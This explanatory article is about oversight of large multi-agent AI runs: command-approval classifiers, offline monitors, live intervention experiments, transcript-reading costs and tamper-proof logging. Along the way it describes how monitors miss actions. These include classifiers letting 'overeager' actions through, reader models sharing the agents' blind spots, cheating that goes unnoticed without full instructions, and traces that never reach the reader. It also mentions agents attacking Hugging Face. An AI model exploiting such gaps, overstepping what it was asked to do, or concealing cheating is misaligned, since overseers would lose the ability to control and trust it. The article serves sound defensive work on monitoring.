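All of these tools can work after the agents have finished, when some damage may be permanent. Martin describes a run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The run lasted 28.7 hours and produced about 2 billion output tokens. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all of the agents' actions offline.

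The classifier can prevent a harmful action, but it has to decide quickly about one command or edit. The offline monitor has more time and can consider actions together, but it can only report what has already happened. The agents also worked in isolated environments without internet access, so the system didn't depend entirely on either check.

The trade news site forkast.news reports error rates for a similar classifier that approves commands in Claude Code. It blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if it checked 10,000 harmless commands and 100 overeager ones, it would block 40 of the harmless ones and let 17 of the overeager ones run. If an offline monitor independently caught 83% of those 17, it would miss about three, though all 17 would already have run. The monitor would miss more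 if it tended to overlook the same actions as the classifier.

These errors look less serious when the alternative is human approval. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and many had probably stopped reading them. Garg considered requiring personal approval before an orchestrator launched any subagents, but dropped the idea because the approvals would soon have become automatic.

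Noticing trouble during a run is easier than fixing it. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs in the simulated store, with a chance to replace one irreversible action before it happened. Without knowing which runs would fail, each model stepped in during at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and one to eight of the 25 successful ones. These interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points.

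GPT-6.1 Sol repaired failures worth 45 points when it read the finished runs, but only 31 points when it watched them live. When watching live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol, but a company that wants a live monitor should still test it on runs in progress.

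### The cost of importing a raw transcript

An orchestrator could read its subagents' traces itself, which would remove one layer of reporting. But the transcripts would stay in its context, as they did in Garg's session, and the model would process them again on every turn unless something removed them. Over another 50 turns, a 40,000-token transcript would add 2 million tokens of processing. Garg also thinks, based on a few sessions and not a measurement, that the extra text makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters, even when there is plenty of room left. Garg's remedy was a standing instruction not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.

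A separate reader avoids this problem because the transcript fills the reader's context and only the answer goes back to the supervisor. Insights Generator goes further by having its agents handle traces through Python functions that return only combined results. But an Insights Generator analysis still cost an average of $44 and took 48 minutes on two sets of relatively short traces. On the longer professional tasks, each round of analysis cost about $174 when the researchers set no limit. That is expensive for one routine code review, but it is a small amount to spend on investigating a fault that affects thousands of runs.

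### Shared blind spots and missing records

A reader that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do. *ReplayRCA* offers some indirect evidence about how much a different model would help. With the best single model's corrections, the agents succeeded in 56% of their attempts. Choosing the most successful model's correction for each failure would have raised this to 72%. Part of that gain is luck, because the corrections are chosen after their results are known, but it suggests that different models miss different problems. For five of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models' corrections worked, so adding readers would help only up to a point.

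Like people, models may need context that the trace lacks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reader can't recognize cheating without the full instructions the agent received.

The software's report is another summary, and it too can leave out the important line. Sumers and colleagues' citations and *LEDGER*'s links reduce this risk, because a person can open the evidence for a claim. They help little when the software has overlooked something, because the report then contains no claim to check. The overseer can find such omissions only by opening some traces that the software didn't flag.

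The records also have to be complete and kept where the agents can't alter them. In the run of 1,000 agents, each agent could access the shared database, the code repository and the Claude model only through a gateway outside its own environment. Software in that position can log those requests without giving the agents a way to change the log.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them, as in Anthropic's first search. Outside investigators had a similar problem in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total and used roughly $400,000 in AI model credits, but they received a more comprehensive set of transcripts only on their third visit, after their second draft had pointed out gaps. A reader can't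 flag a trace it never receives, so the overseer should compare the harness's list of runs with the list of traces the reader received.
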